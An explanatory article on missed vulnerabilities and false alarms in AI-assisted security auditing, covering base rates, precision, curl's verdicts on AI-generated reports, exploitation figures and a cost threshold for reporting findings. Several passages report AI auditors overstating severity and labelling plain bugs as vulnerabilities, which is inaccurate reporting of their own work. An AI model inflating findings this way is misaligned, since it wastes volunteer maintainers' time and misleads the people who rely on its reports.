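# Missed vulnerabilities and false alarms in AI-assisted security auditing

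## What counts as a miss and what counts as a false alarm?

Security auditing is the search of software for flaws that an attacker could use. A miss, or false negative, is a real flaw that the auditor overlooks or that somebody finds and then dismisses. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported flaw that turns out not to be a vulnerability. An auditor can miss less by reporting every suspicion, but this wastes a great deal of other people's time. Reporting only certainties avoids that problem but leaves real flaws unreported. AI models have changed this tradeoff by making reports easy to produce, while people still have to check them.

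What counts as a miss or a false alarm depends on who judges the claim and on what the software's makers have committed to protecting.

### From a suspected flaw to a fix

The closest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE Program, an international effort that catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, a "CVE". Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading secrets, tampering with data or knocking out a service. The definition also covers any conditions that let someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. It excludes odd behaviour with no security impact, the theft of hardware and, as a rule, a well-documented setting that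 an authorised user chose to change. If a product's supplier decides that something is a vulnerability, everyone else should normally agree. If doubt remains after an honest effort to decide, the rules favour assigning a number. The CVE Program expects disagreement and has a procedure for disputes.

A finding is one claimed flaw, before anyone has judged whether it is real. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor (or volunteer maintainers, in open-source software) must validate the report and write the fix, and the people who run the software must then install it. Security workers call validation and prioritisation "triage", which means deciding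 whether a finding is real, how serious it is and what to do about it.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program and library with about thirty billion installations, publish their verdicts on vulnerability reports in unusual detail. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes the procedure on the blog where *curl on OSS-Scanner* appears. Since late October 2026, the maintainers have handled all but the most serious reports in public. They tag each new report ASSESS, discuss it, and then replace the tag with a severity of LOW or MEDIUM, or with NONE if they see no vulnerability. They merge a fix as soon as it works, and publish the CVE and an advisory on the day of the next release.

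Findings reach maintainers from several sources. Static analysis tools search source code without running it. Some turn a program into a database and query it for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation (Xiong and Zhang, 2026, *Sifting the Noise*). Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A bug bounty pays outsiders for what they find. Curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over 100,000 dollars, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. An AI auditor is a model or agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and often writes a proof of concept (an input or script that triggers the flaw). An AI code reviewer has the narrower job of commenting on each proposed change before developers merge it.

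### Why rare flaws make good detectors noisy

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which are vulnerable. A detector examines every function, catching 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the sound ones.

| | Vulnerable (20) | Sound (9,980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | True positives: 18 | False positives: about 100 |
| Not reported | False negatives: 2 | True negatives: about 9,880 |

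Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall is the share of all real vulnerabilities that the detector reports: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of reported findings that are real: 18 of about 118, or 15%.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the detector flags: about 100 of 9,980, or 1%.
- The base rate is the share of examined items that really are vulnerable: 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%.

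If 20 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, a detector that catches 18 of them with a 1% false positive rate also flags about 100 sound functions. Its user must read about 118 findings to reach the 18 real ones, a precision of 15%. False findings outnumber real ones because the base rate is low, with 499 sound functions for every vulnerable one. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 10 false findings and raises precision to 64%. Raising recall does far less, since a detector that caught all 20 flaws but kept the 1% rate would reach a precision of only 17%.

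Precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. At least half of the findings are real only if *f* is no higher than *rb* / (1 − *b*), which is 0.18% in this example.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, of which twenty came from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack record would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond to them. These numbers are assumptions, like the 20 vulnerable functions above, but the conclusion holds whenever the thing sought is rare.

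Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. The detector in the example is 99% accurate, and a detector that never reported anything would be 99.8% accurate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) reject accuracy for this reason in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, and *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) finds precision and recall more informative than accuracy. The later study adds that the rarity of vulnerable code can cause misses as well as false alarms. A model trained mostly on secure code tends to fit that code well and vulnerable code badly, which raises its false negative rate.

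A precision figure measured on one body of code also doesn't carry over to another. Ding and colleagues built a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, a base rate of about 3%. In the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite that Xiong and Zhang used, 1,415 of 2,740 cases are vulnerable, or 52%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 73% on the Ding dataset and 99% on the OWASP Benchmark, compared with 15% on the program with 20 flaws.

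People also use "false positive rate" in two senses. The strict sense is the share of sound items that are flagged. Xiong and Zhang use it when they report that four static analysis tools, taken together, flagged over 92% of the benchmark's sound cases. Others mean the share of reported findings that are false, which is one minus precision. The 10% limit for warnings during code review in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* uses this looser sense. For the detector in the example, the rate is 1% in the strict sense and 85% in the loose one. Calculating the strict rate requires a count of the sound items examined, and there is no obvious count when an agent explores a codebase freely and returns a list of findings. Precision can still be calculated by having someone judge the findings on that list.

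### The verdicts a finding can receive

Some findings are plainly wrong. Xiong and Zhang describe a Java program that stores a user's input under one key of a table and a harmless constant under another, then builds a system command from the constant. Two widely used static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, both warn that a user could inject a command. Both warnings are false because the input never reaches the command. The tools track data going into and out of the table, but not which key the data is stored under.

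Most of the argument is over findings that are partly true. On 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of LOW severity, including one that OSS Scanner had rated MEDIUM. They judged 36 to be "just bugs" and three to be not bugs at all. The remaining claim was wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

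Forty of the 45 reports (89%) were false alarms if the term covers anything other than a vulnerability, but only four (9%) were if it means a finding with no defect behind it. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that findings were far too readily labeled as vulnerabilities. Under the first definition, a plain bug is a false alarm even when the maintainers are glad to fix it, so any count of false alarms needs to come with the name of whoever judged the findings.

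| Verdict | What the judge decided | False positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The flaw is real and breaks a protection the project promises | No |
| Plain bug | The defect is real, but the project does not count it as a security matter | Yes |
| Duplicate | The flaw is real, but somebody had already reported it | No, though it brings no news |
| Outside the promise | The behaviour is real, but the project never undertook to prevent it | Yes |
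| Overrated | The vulnerability is real but less serious than claimed | No, though the rating is wrong |
| Wrong | The code does not behave as the finding claims | Yes |

Findings most often fall outside what a project promises because they describe documented behaviour. In May 2026, curl's security team reviewed five findings from Mythos, an Anthropic model. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was a plain bug, and three were false positives describing shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. An auditor that reads only the code cannot know which shortcomings the documentation covers.

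Bounty platforms use similar categories for reports. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* lists duplicate, informative, out of scope, not applicable and spam among the reasons for closing a report. On HackerOne, the platform curl used, a report that has passed triage can in rare cases still be reclassified as a duplicate or as "informative".

The results also depend on how duplicates are counted. The "true positive rate" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts them as true, along with real findings that maintainers decline to fix. That is one reason outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, while curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of those they reviewed. The dashboard also keeps separate severity ratings from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer, which can differ a good deal. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that of 1,752 findings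 its model had rated high or critical, reviewers found 1,587 valid, of which 1,094 were as serious as claimed and 493 were less serious.

The distinction between a vulnerability and a plain bug is the hardest to keep consistent. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could wrongly accept a security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December but refused it a CVE, because the internet's naming system does not allow such addresses and an attacker would have needed several other unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and it took until 24 June 2026 to side with curl. By November 2025 the maintainers had also begun to apply a stricter standard for LOW vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 "just bugs" might have earned a CVE a year earlier.

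*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer who saw it took no positive action. This category includes real faults that developers failed to understand and excludes mistaken warnings that prompted someone to tidy the code. The test avoids the question of what is really a flaw and measures whether a tool is useful to the people who read its warnings. This is awkward for security because an ignored vulnerability counts as the tool's false alarm, even though it is also a miss on the ordinary definition.

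### Why misses are mostly invisible

Someone always learns of a false alarm, because investigating it takes time, but a miss can go unnoticed. In the example of the 10,000 functions, the user can check all 118 findings and separate the real flaws from the false alarms, but nothing shows which of the roughly 9,880 unreported functions contain the two missed flaws. Any one unreported function has a 99.98% probability of being sound, but this is little assurance that the program is secure, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

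Misses come to light when someone else finds the flaw, which can take decades. The curl project's vulnerability records include a leak that passed one proxy server's login details to another, and it affects versions as far back as 7.12.0, released in 2004. Every review of that code that failed to notice the leak was a miss, but nobody could have counted it as one until the leak was found. The maintainers learned of a more serious flaw only on 15 September 2026, in a year when researchers using AI were sending them many reports. In rare conditions, that flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of anyone uploading to it. It was one of only three flaws the maintainers had rated HIGH since 2021.

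The same difficulty arises in measuring the harm from a policy that reduces the number of reports. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg could describe the relief within days. He later wrote "We don't know yet" about whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

A flaw that is found and then dismissed at least leaves a record. The person who reported the certificate bug knew it had been rejected and could appeal. But when an AI filter (a model that judges other tools' findings) discards a finding before anyone sees it, there may be no one to object.

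Recall is much harder to measure than precision because its denominator is the number of all real vulnerabilities, which nobody knows for software in use. Researchers count known ones instead. In the usual method, as Ding and colleagues describe it, researchers collect the code changes that fixed published vulnerabilities. They label the old version of every changed function "vulnerable", and the new versions and all unchanged functions "non-vulnerable". Both labels can be wrong. When three of Ding's team checked 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from one widely used dataset, CodeXGLUE, only 24% were vulnerable. If a detector correctly passed over the rest, each would still be counted as a miss. The "non-vulnerable" functions include any with undiscovered flaws, and a detector that found such a flaw would be counted as raising a false alarm.

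## What does each error cost, and how sure must a finding be before it is reported?

A missed flaw does no harm until an attacker uses it, and another researcher may find it first. The expected cost of a miss is the probability that an attacker finds and exploits the flaw before users have a fix, multiplied by the harm that would follow. For example, a 1% chance of a $2 million loss has an expected cost of $20,000. A false alarm typically takes only a few hours of somebody's time, but that loss is certain.

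### How often attackers exploit a flaw

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, identified 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% for the first half of 2025. It fell because new CVEs increased faster than newly exploited vulnerabilities, by 45% compared with 10% over the previous six months. The research group Epoch AI counted serious CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found that the June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

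The 1.4% is a ratio between two flows, and the probability that attackers will eventually exploit a given flaw may well be higher. Attackers often take months or years to get to a vulnerability, so they have not yet tried many of the newest CVEs. The figure also omits attacks that nobody noticed. The rate depends on which flaws one counts, too. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, looked only at newly disclosed flaws scoring 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale, and found that confirmed exploitation rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, so a finding in a WordPress plugin deserves more worry than an average finding.

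So far, flaws found with AI look about as dangerous as other flaws. Garrity checked 1,061 of them against the list of exploited vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

All these figures describe published vulnerabilities, but a missed flaw is still unpublished, so an attacker has to find it unaided. In 23% of VulnCheck's exploited cases, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. Applying that share to the 1.4% gives about one published CVE in 300. Sophos, a security company, describes such a case from 2022 in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. It paid a researcher $20,000 for a flaw, then discovered that attackers had been using it before the report arrived.

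In the other 77% of cases, the first evidence of exploitation came after publication, when the advisory or patch could have shown attackers where to look. AI has made it faster to turn a patch into a working attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand did this in half an hour. Finding and fixing a flaw therefore adds some risk for users who are slow to update, which offsets part of the benefit to everyone else.

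### Has AI made it likelier that someone else finds the same flaw?

The chance that an attacker finds a missed flaw is hard to observe, so researchers study how often two independent searchers find the same one. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted those that two different parties had disclosed. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates were between 1% and 9%. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

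The think tank RAND reached a lower figure in 2017 by tracking a stockpile of secret flaws. Others had discovered about 5.7% of them after a year and 40% after 14 years, CyberScoop reported. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset was small and that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, while the worry is about adversaries who find flaws and keep quiet. Herr and colleagues' data have a similar gap because they cover only people who reported what they found.

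In 2026 maintainers began to describe an unusual number of duplicate reports. Tarreau (2026), the lead developer of the traffic-distribution software HAProxy, wrote in April that the Linux kernel's security list was receiving duplicates every day, "something that never happened before". Reports to the list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and most were correct. The thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a security mailing list, has similar accounts (an LLM is a large language model, the AI behind these tools). Greg KH (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable versions, reported that different groups were sending in the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once.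 That would be well over twice the rate Herr and colleagues found, though it is one developer's impression of one project. Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned that ten people had already reported it, all within six weeks.

Controlled comparisons suggest much less overlap between models' findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the firm Echo ran three models from different companies on the same three open-source projects, with the same instructions. After Echo removed repeats, documented behaviour and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found just one of these issues, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

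These results can both be right, because many people are searching. Suppose each searcher independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. Any two searchers will rarely both find it, but the chance that at least one of *n* other searchers finds it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% with ten others and 63% with a hundred. AI can raise the rediscovery rate just by letting more people search, even if each model's findings look haphazard.

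The odds of detection also vary widely between flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that the analyzer of their company, AISLE, had already found. The models received the relevant files but no description of the flaw. The best model found 65 in four passes. When the models also had a generated briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed another 11. Of the 21, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, which are common in web applications. Nine of the 11 were in C, which is common in older infrastructure.

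David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, used six harder flaws linked to Mythos, in operating systems and video software. Three other models each had three attempts at every flaw and were again given the right file. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded, four of them on the same flaw, an oversized copy into a fixed buffer in the FreeBSD operating system. The models usually settled early on some other plausible problem in the file. Stronger models have since appeared, and real attackers can make more than three attempts. But both experiments told the models where to look, which an attacker would have to work out.

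The maintainers' accounts are good evidence that AI has raised the rediscovery rate for flaws that popular tools find easily. Nobody has measured the increase across software in general, and it may be small for subtle flaws in C code. Two people can also find the same flaw without AI. In May 2026, a second researcher published a serious Linux weakness while the first finder was still keeping it secret for the maintainers. The second researcher told iTnews that no AI was involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

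Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the mailing-list thread that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, since a single malicious user of a similar model could find and exploit it. The argument holds even if the average rate of rediscovery is low, as long as maintainers cannot tell who else has looked, which is normally true. Missing a flaw that a cheap model can find is therefore more likely to lead to exploitation than missing the same flaw was in 2017.

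### What a false alarm costs

Someone must read each finding and understand the code to decide whether the problem is real. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who spent an average of 10 to 20 minutes on each static-analysis alarm. More than 76% of the alarms were false. When a developer judged an alarm false, a second reviewer checked it to avoid discarding a real bug. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the 328 false alarms in the study's dataset would take 55 to 109 hours to review. These alarms were about ordinary programming errors such as dividing by zero, many of which would not be security flaws even if real.

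Reports from outsiders take longer to check because the reader must also reproduce the attack and judge its consequences. At the software company Splunk, checking a bounty report took two or three hours, and a complex one took five or six or more, according to Nitu in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*. At curl, each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, and curl had just received eight worthless reports in a week. Some of its volunteers had perhaps three hours a week for the whole project.

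*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, estimates that each issue takes hours to days to assess, and that higher-quality reports take longer. Reviewers can quickly reject a report that contains an obviously invented function name, but they have to read all of a technically accurate report that misjudges the security consequences. A vivid fabrication can waste even more time. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a reported attack that turned out to be entirely made up.

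Besides taking time to check, false alarms delay work on real reports. People who see too many false alarms also stop paying attention and leave the tool's real findings unread. Stenberg has written of the "emotional toll" on volunteers, which matters when a project depends on their willingness to continue.

Sophos' bounty programme has received 7,091 submissions since 2017 and paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities, or about one in five. If checking each submission took two or three hours, the time Nitu gives for Splunk, Sophos would have spent 11 to 16 hours on checking per paid vulnerability. The average reward was about 447 dollars. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, the checking would have cost roughly two to four times as much as the rewards.

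### Who pays

The person who decides to send a report often bears little of the cost if it is wrong.

| | If a real flaw is missed | If a false alarm is sent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Loses a possible reward | Loses little beyond computing time and some reputation |
| Volunteer maintainer | May face an emergency fix later | Spends unpaid hours checking |
| Vendor | Pays for the response and may lose customers | Pays staff to check |
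| User | Suffers the theft or the outage | Waits longer for fixes to real flaws |

Suppose a report costs one dollar to generate and send, and a valid one earns 500 dollars. Sending a report is then profitable on average if its chance of being valid exceeds one in 500. At that threshold, a reporter sends 499 false alarms for every valid report, and the maintainers check them all. Bounty platforms lower the reputation of people who send bad reports, but as Stenberg pointed out, a newcomer can open another account.

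If reporters paid a refundable deposit of 25 dollars and lost it when a report was invalid, they would profit on average only from reports with more than about a 5% chance of being valid. Stenberg thought a fee would be rather hostile for an open-source project, and curl had no means of handling the money.

The more common remedy is to make the reporter do the checking. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now expects bounty hunters to verify and reproduce an AI-assisted finding and attach a working proof of concept, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft applied the same principle to their own scans. The companies started with thousands of raw AI findings, took on the work of checking them, and sent 99 checked reports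 privately to six open-source projects.

False alarms are less of a burden for attackers than for maintainers. An attacker with 100 candidate flaws can try them on a private copy of the software and discard whatever fails, without having to explain the root cause, consult the project's documentation, agree on a severity or answer the reporter. One success may justify the other 99 attempts, and a successful attack proves the flaw is real. A maintainer must give every candidate a defensible verdict, and dismissing a real flaw leaves users exposed.

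In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that the difference is large. Valsorda thinks the scarce resource is now the ability to tell which potential issues are real, and that attackers "probably have the same triage bottleneck". This is plausible for flaws that take days of work to exploit, since each failed attempt wastes a lot of time. But attackers do seem to have an advantage when they can test a candidate flaw in a web application with one request.

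### The reporting threshold

These costs determine how likely a finding must be before it is worth reporting. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is a real vulnerability, and let

- *B* be the benefit of reporting a real one, meaning the expected harm it prevents after subtracting the cost of the fix;
- *V* be the cost of checking, which somebody pays whether the finding is real or not;
- *F* be the extra cost of a false alarm, such as a second review or lost trust.

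Reporting the finding gains *B* with probability *p*, costs *V* for certain, and costs *F* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain is

*pB* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *F*) is greater than *V* + *F*, so the finding is worth reporting when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*).

Take a checking cost of 100 dollars and an extra false-alarm cost of 50 dollars. Only the benefit varies in this table:

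| Benefit of reporting a real flaw | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| 20,000 dollars | 0.75% |
| 5,000 dollars | 3% |
| 1,000 dollars | 14% |
| 300 dollars | 43% |
| 100 dollars | 100% |

If reporting a real vulnerability saves 20,000 dollars, a finding with one chance in 130 of being real is worth checking. If it saves 300 dollars, which could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 300,000-dollar loss, the finding should be reported only if it is nearly as likely to be real as not. At 100 dollars, the benefit only just covers the cost of the check, so reporting gains nothing even when the finding is certain to be real. Below 100 dollars, such findings should not be reported, however certain they are.

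Whether a detector is worth using depends on the value of the flaws it finds as well as its precision. The detector described earlier produced 18 real findings and about 100 false ones, a precision of 15%, with 16,800 dollars in checking and false-alarm costs. If each real flaw is worth 20,000 dollars, the list yields 360,000 dollars of benefit. If each is worth 300 dollars, the benefit is only 5,400 dollars, and the user loses 11,400 dollars.

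The threshold applies to each finding separately. A list with a precision of 15% may contain some findings that are almost certainly real and many that are very unlikely to be, and the user does best by keeping only the first kind. This requires the auditor to rank its findings by how likely they are to be real.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) proposes that its automated code reviewer make comments that maximise the probability of being correct times the cost saved (*B*), minus the cost of human verification (*V*), minus the probability of being incorrect times the cost of a false alarm (*F*). This is the expected gain above, so requiring it to be positive gives the same threshold.

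Trębacz and colleagues concluded that a reviewer people use all day should put precision first, even at somewhat lower recall. They reasoned that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, which implies that *F* is large. They also noted that a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in a private research notebook. That comment belongs below the last row of the table.

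OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off for the automated checks it uses when training models to write code, accepting more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. No developer has to read each alarm, so *V* and *F* are much smaller and the threshold drops.

The same logic applies when findings pass through more than one stage of checking. Du and colleagues found that an AI check of a static-analysis alarm cost between 0.11 cents and 12 cents. If catching a real flaw brings a benefit of 300 dollars and false alarms have no extra cost, a 12-cent check would be worth running on any finding with more than a 0.04% chance of being real. The finding would still need a 43% chance of being real before it was worth a person's time. An auditor can therefore run the cheap check on many unlikely findings and report only the likelier ones, provided that the check doesn't discard real flaws.

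### When the triage queue is full

Maintainers often have limited time to check reports, so the effect of a false alarm depends on what else is waiting, which we have ignored so far by considering each finding alone. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for security reports and each check takes two hours, so it can check ten. If 30 reports arrive, three of them real, and the team picks at random, it will check one real report on average. If 20 more false alarms arrive, the average drops to 0.6. More real vulnerabilities now go unchecked, even though the auditors found just as many as before.

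The formula can include this by adding the value of the displaced work to the checking cost. If a check takes two hours and each hour displaces 2,000 dollars of benefit, *V* rises from 100 dollars to 4,100. With a benefit of 20,000 dollars, the threshold becomes 4,150 / 20,050, or about 21%, compared with 0.75% when the team had time to spare. For a flaw worth 300 dollars, the threshold exceeds 100%, so when the queue is full, even a certain finding of that value would not meet it.

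A displacement cost of 2,000 dollars an hour is roughly what a team loses when the next report in line has a one-in-five chance of being a 20,000-dollar flaw and takes two hours to check. A team with a full queue should rank reports by expected benefit per hour and work down the list until time runs out. The last report it reaches sets the threshold. Findings that are quick to check have a lower threshold. One that takes ten minutes to settle displaces only 333 dollars of benefit, and its threshold is 2.4%. If the displaced reports are delayed rather than dropped, the cost is lower than 2,000 dollars an hour, since the team loses only the protection it would have had during the wait.

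Simecek and colleagues' experiment shows how much the state of the queue can matter. Giving the ten models a generated briefing on the code raised their combined total of rediscovered vulnerabilities from 493 to 514, counting each model's successes separately, and the number of distinct findings from 1,664 to 2,088. That is still only about four findings per rediscovery on average, but the briefing added 424 findings for 21 more rediscoveries, or about 20 for each one. This implies that each extra finding has around a 5% chance of being real. For 20,000-dollar flaws, 5% is far above the reporting threshold for a team with spare time but far below it for a team with a full queue. The 5% estimate could be too low, because some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws outside the benchmark, or too high, because the gain of 21 is small enough to be chance.

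Anthropic has met the same limit from the reporter's side. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that nearly five months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software, under 10% of its 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic calls independent human triage and review "the rate limiting step". In 18 cases someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Holding findings back until people have checked them keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but it also delays the reports they need to fix real flaws.

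A project can expand its capacity to handle reports, as the Linux kernel's security list did by bringing in more maintainers when the volume of correct reports rose. But people who can judge such reports are scarce, and iTnews quotes the developer Greg Dahlman's view that AI has reduced the effort of finding and reporting flaws far more than the effort of fixing them. As long as that holds, most queues will be closer to the 21% case than to the 0.75% case.

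### Are misses always worse?

Whether an auditor should report every suspicion depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. A break-in can cost millions, while a false alarm wastes an afternoon, so one exploited flaw outweighs one wasted check. But most missed flaws are never exploited as far as anyone knows, and false alarms are usually much more numerous.

The threshold already accounts for a miss being far worse than a false alarm. At 0.75%, it allows more than 130 false alarms for each real flaw caught. Reporting everything would be justified only if the benefit of catching a flaw were enormous. Suppose that fixing each flaw in the program with 10,000 functions and 20 flaws is worth a million dollars. The threshold then falls to 0.015%, below the 0.2% chance that a function picked at random is vulnerable, so the rule favours examining every function by hand. At two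 hours each, this would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. That may be worthwhile for some software, but the owner would be paying for a complete manual audit, and an AI auditor that flagged every function would have contributed nothing to it.

For most projects, the claim fails because people have to review the reports. Once false alarms displace real reports in the queue, an auditor that reports everything causes misses too, so there is no longer a choice between the two errors. CyberScoop quotes Grant Bourzikas, the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that a bias towards speculative findings is reasonable in a tool for exploration but "ruinous" for a triage queue, where people must take time to dismiss each one. A researcher exploring alone can drop a weak lead at any time, but a maintainer who receives it as a formal report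 is expected to answer.

The claim holds best when a flaw would be severe, attackers could easily find it, and the team has time to check. A suspected login bypass in a widely used web application would be both severe and easy to find, so it is probably worth two hours of checking even if the chance that it is real is only 2%, while an obscure crash in a test program with the same chance is not.

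### What the formula leaves out

The probability *p* is a guess. Ordinary uncertainty about it does little harm, because the expected gain depends only on the average of the plausible values, but systematic overconfidence is harmful. Suppose an auditor gives its findings a 60% chance of being real when the true figure is 11%, the share of OSS Scanner's findings that curl confirmed. With a benefit of 300 dollars, every finding would appear to clear the 43% threshold, but each would lose about 111 dollars on average. Nitu points out that a claim of "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of cases, known answers and a count of errors.

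The benefit can be inflated in the same way. Garrity compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An auditor that overrates severity also overestimates *B*, so it sets its threshold too low even if its probabilities are right.

The formula treats each finding as independent, but errors often come in groups. An auditor that misunderstands one helper function may report 20 flaws that all depend on the misunderstanding. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being real and is worth 300 dollars. Judged one at a time, none of them meets the threshold. But if they are either all real or all false, the maintainer can check one and drop the other 19 if it is false. With the same costs as before, the group then has an expected gain of about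 265 dollars, even though each finding judged alone has an expected loss.

Grouped errors also make a second opinion from the same model less useful, because the model tends to repeat its own oversights. In Simecek and colleagues' tests, four passes of the strongest model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass from each of four different models had an expected total of 68, even though three of the four were weaker. Agreement between two runs of one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated auditors.

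The formula also leaves out plain bugs, meaning bugs that are not vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability is worth 300 dollars and a plain bug 100, curl's 45 OSS Scanner reports, 36 of them plain bugs, would yield an average gain of 9 dollars each. If plain bugs count as false alarms instead, the average becomes a loss of 111 dollars.

Finally, the threshold depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a flaw would lose a vendor 300 dollars and its users another 19,700. The vendor will apply a threshold of 43% if it considers only its own losses, while its users would want 0.75%. Volunteer maintainers do the checking and receive almost none of the benefit, so a threshold that is right for everyone together may require more work than they can do.

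## What did static analysis and fuzzing show about the trade?

Static analysis tends to raise false alarms, while fuzzing tends to miss vulnerabilities. A static analyser examines code without running it, so it can cover every path through a program, including paths that no real input could take. A fuzzer runs the program, so almost everything it reports really happened, but it can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach. Developers had used both for years before AI auditors appeared, and they left good records of what went wrong.

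### How a static analyser follows data

Many static analysers look for paths from sources to sinks. A source is a point where outside data enters the program. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if an outsider controls its input, such as running a system command or deleting a file. The analyser marks data from a source as "tainted", and the mark carries over when the program copies the data, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. The analyser removes the mark if the data goes through a safety step that it recognises, such as stripping out special characters. If tainted data reaches a sink, the analyser raises an alarm.

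Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no algorithm can work out exactly what every program will do, so analysers have to approximate. An analyser meant to miss nothing must treat a path through the code as possible unless it can rule the path out. Du and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms in large companies to this policy, because analysers simplify features such as external libraries and code compiled only in some configurations. They cite earlier studies in which over 95% of alarms about one common memory error were false in large projects such as the Linux kernel.

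The Java program that Xiong and Zhang took from the OWASP Benchmark shows how approximation causes a false alarm. It stores a harmless constant under key A of a HashMap, a lookup table, and an attacker's value under key B, then builds a system command from the constant. CodeQL and Semgrep ignore the keys, so once the attacker's value is in the table, they treat anything read from it as tainted, including the constant.

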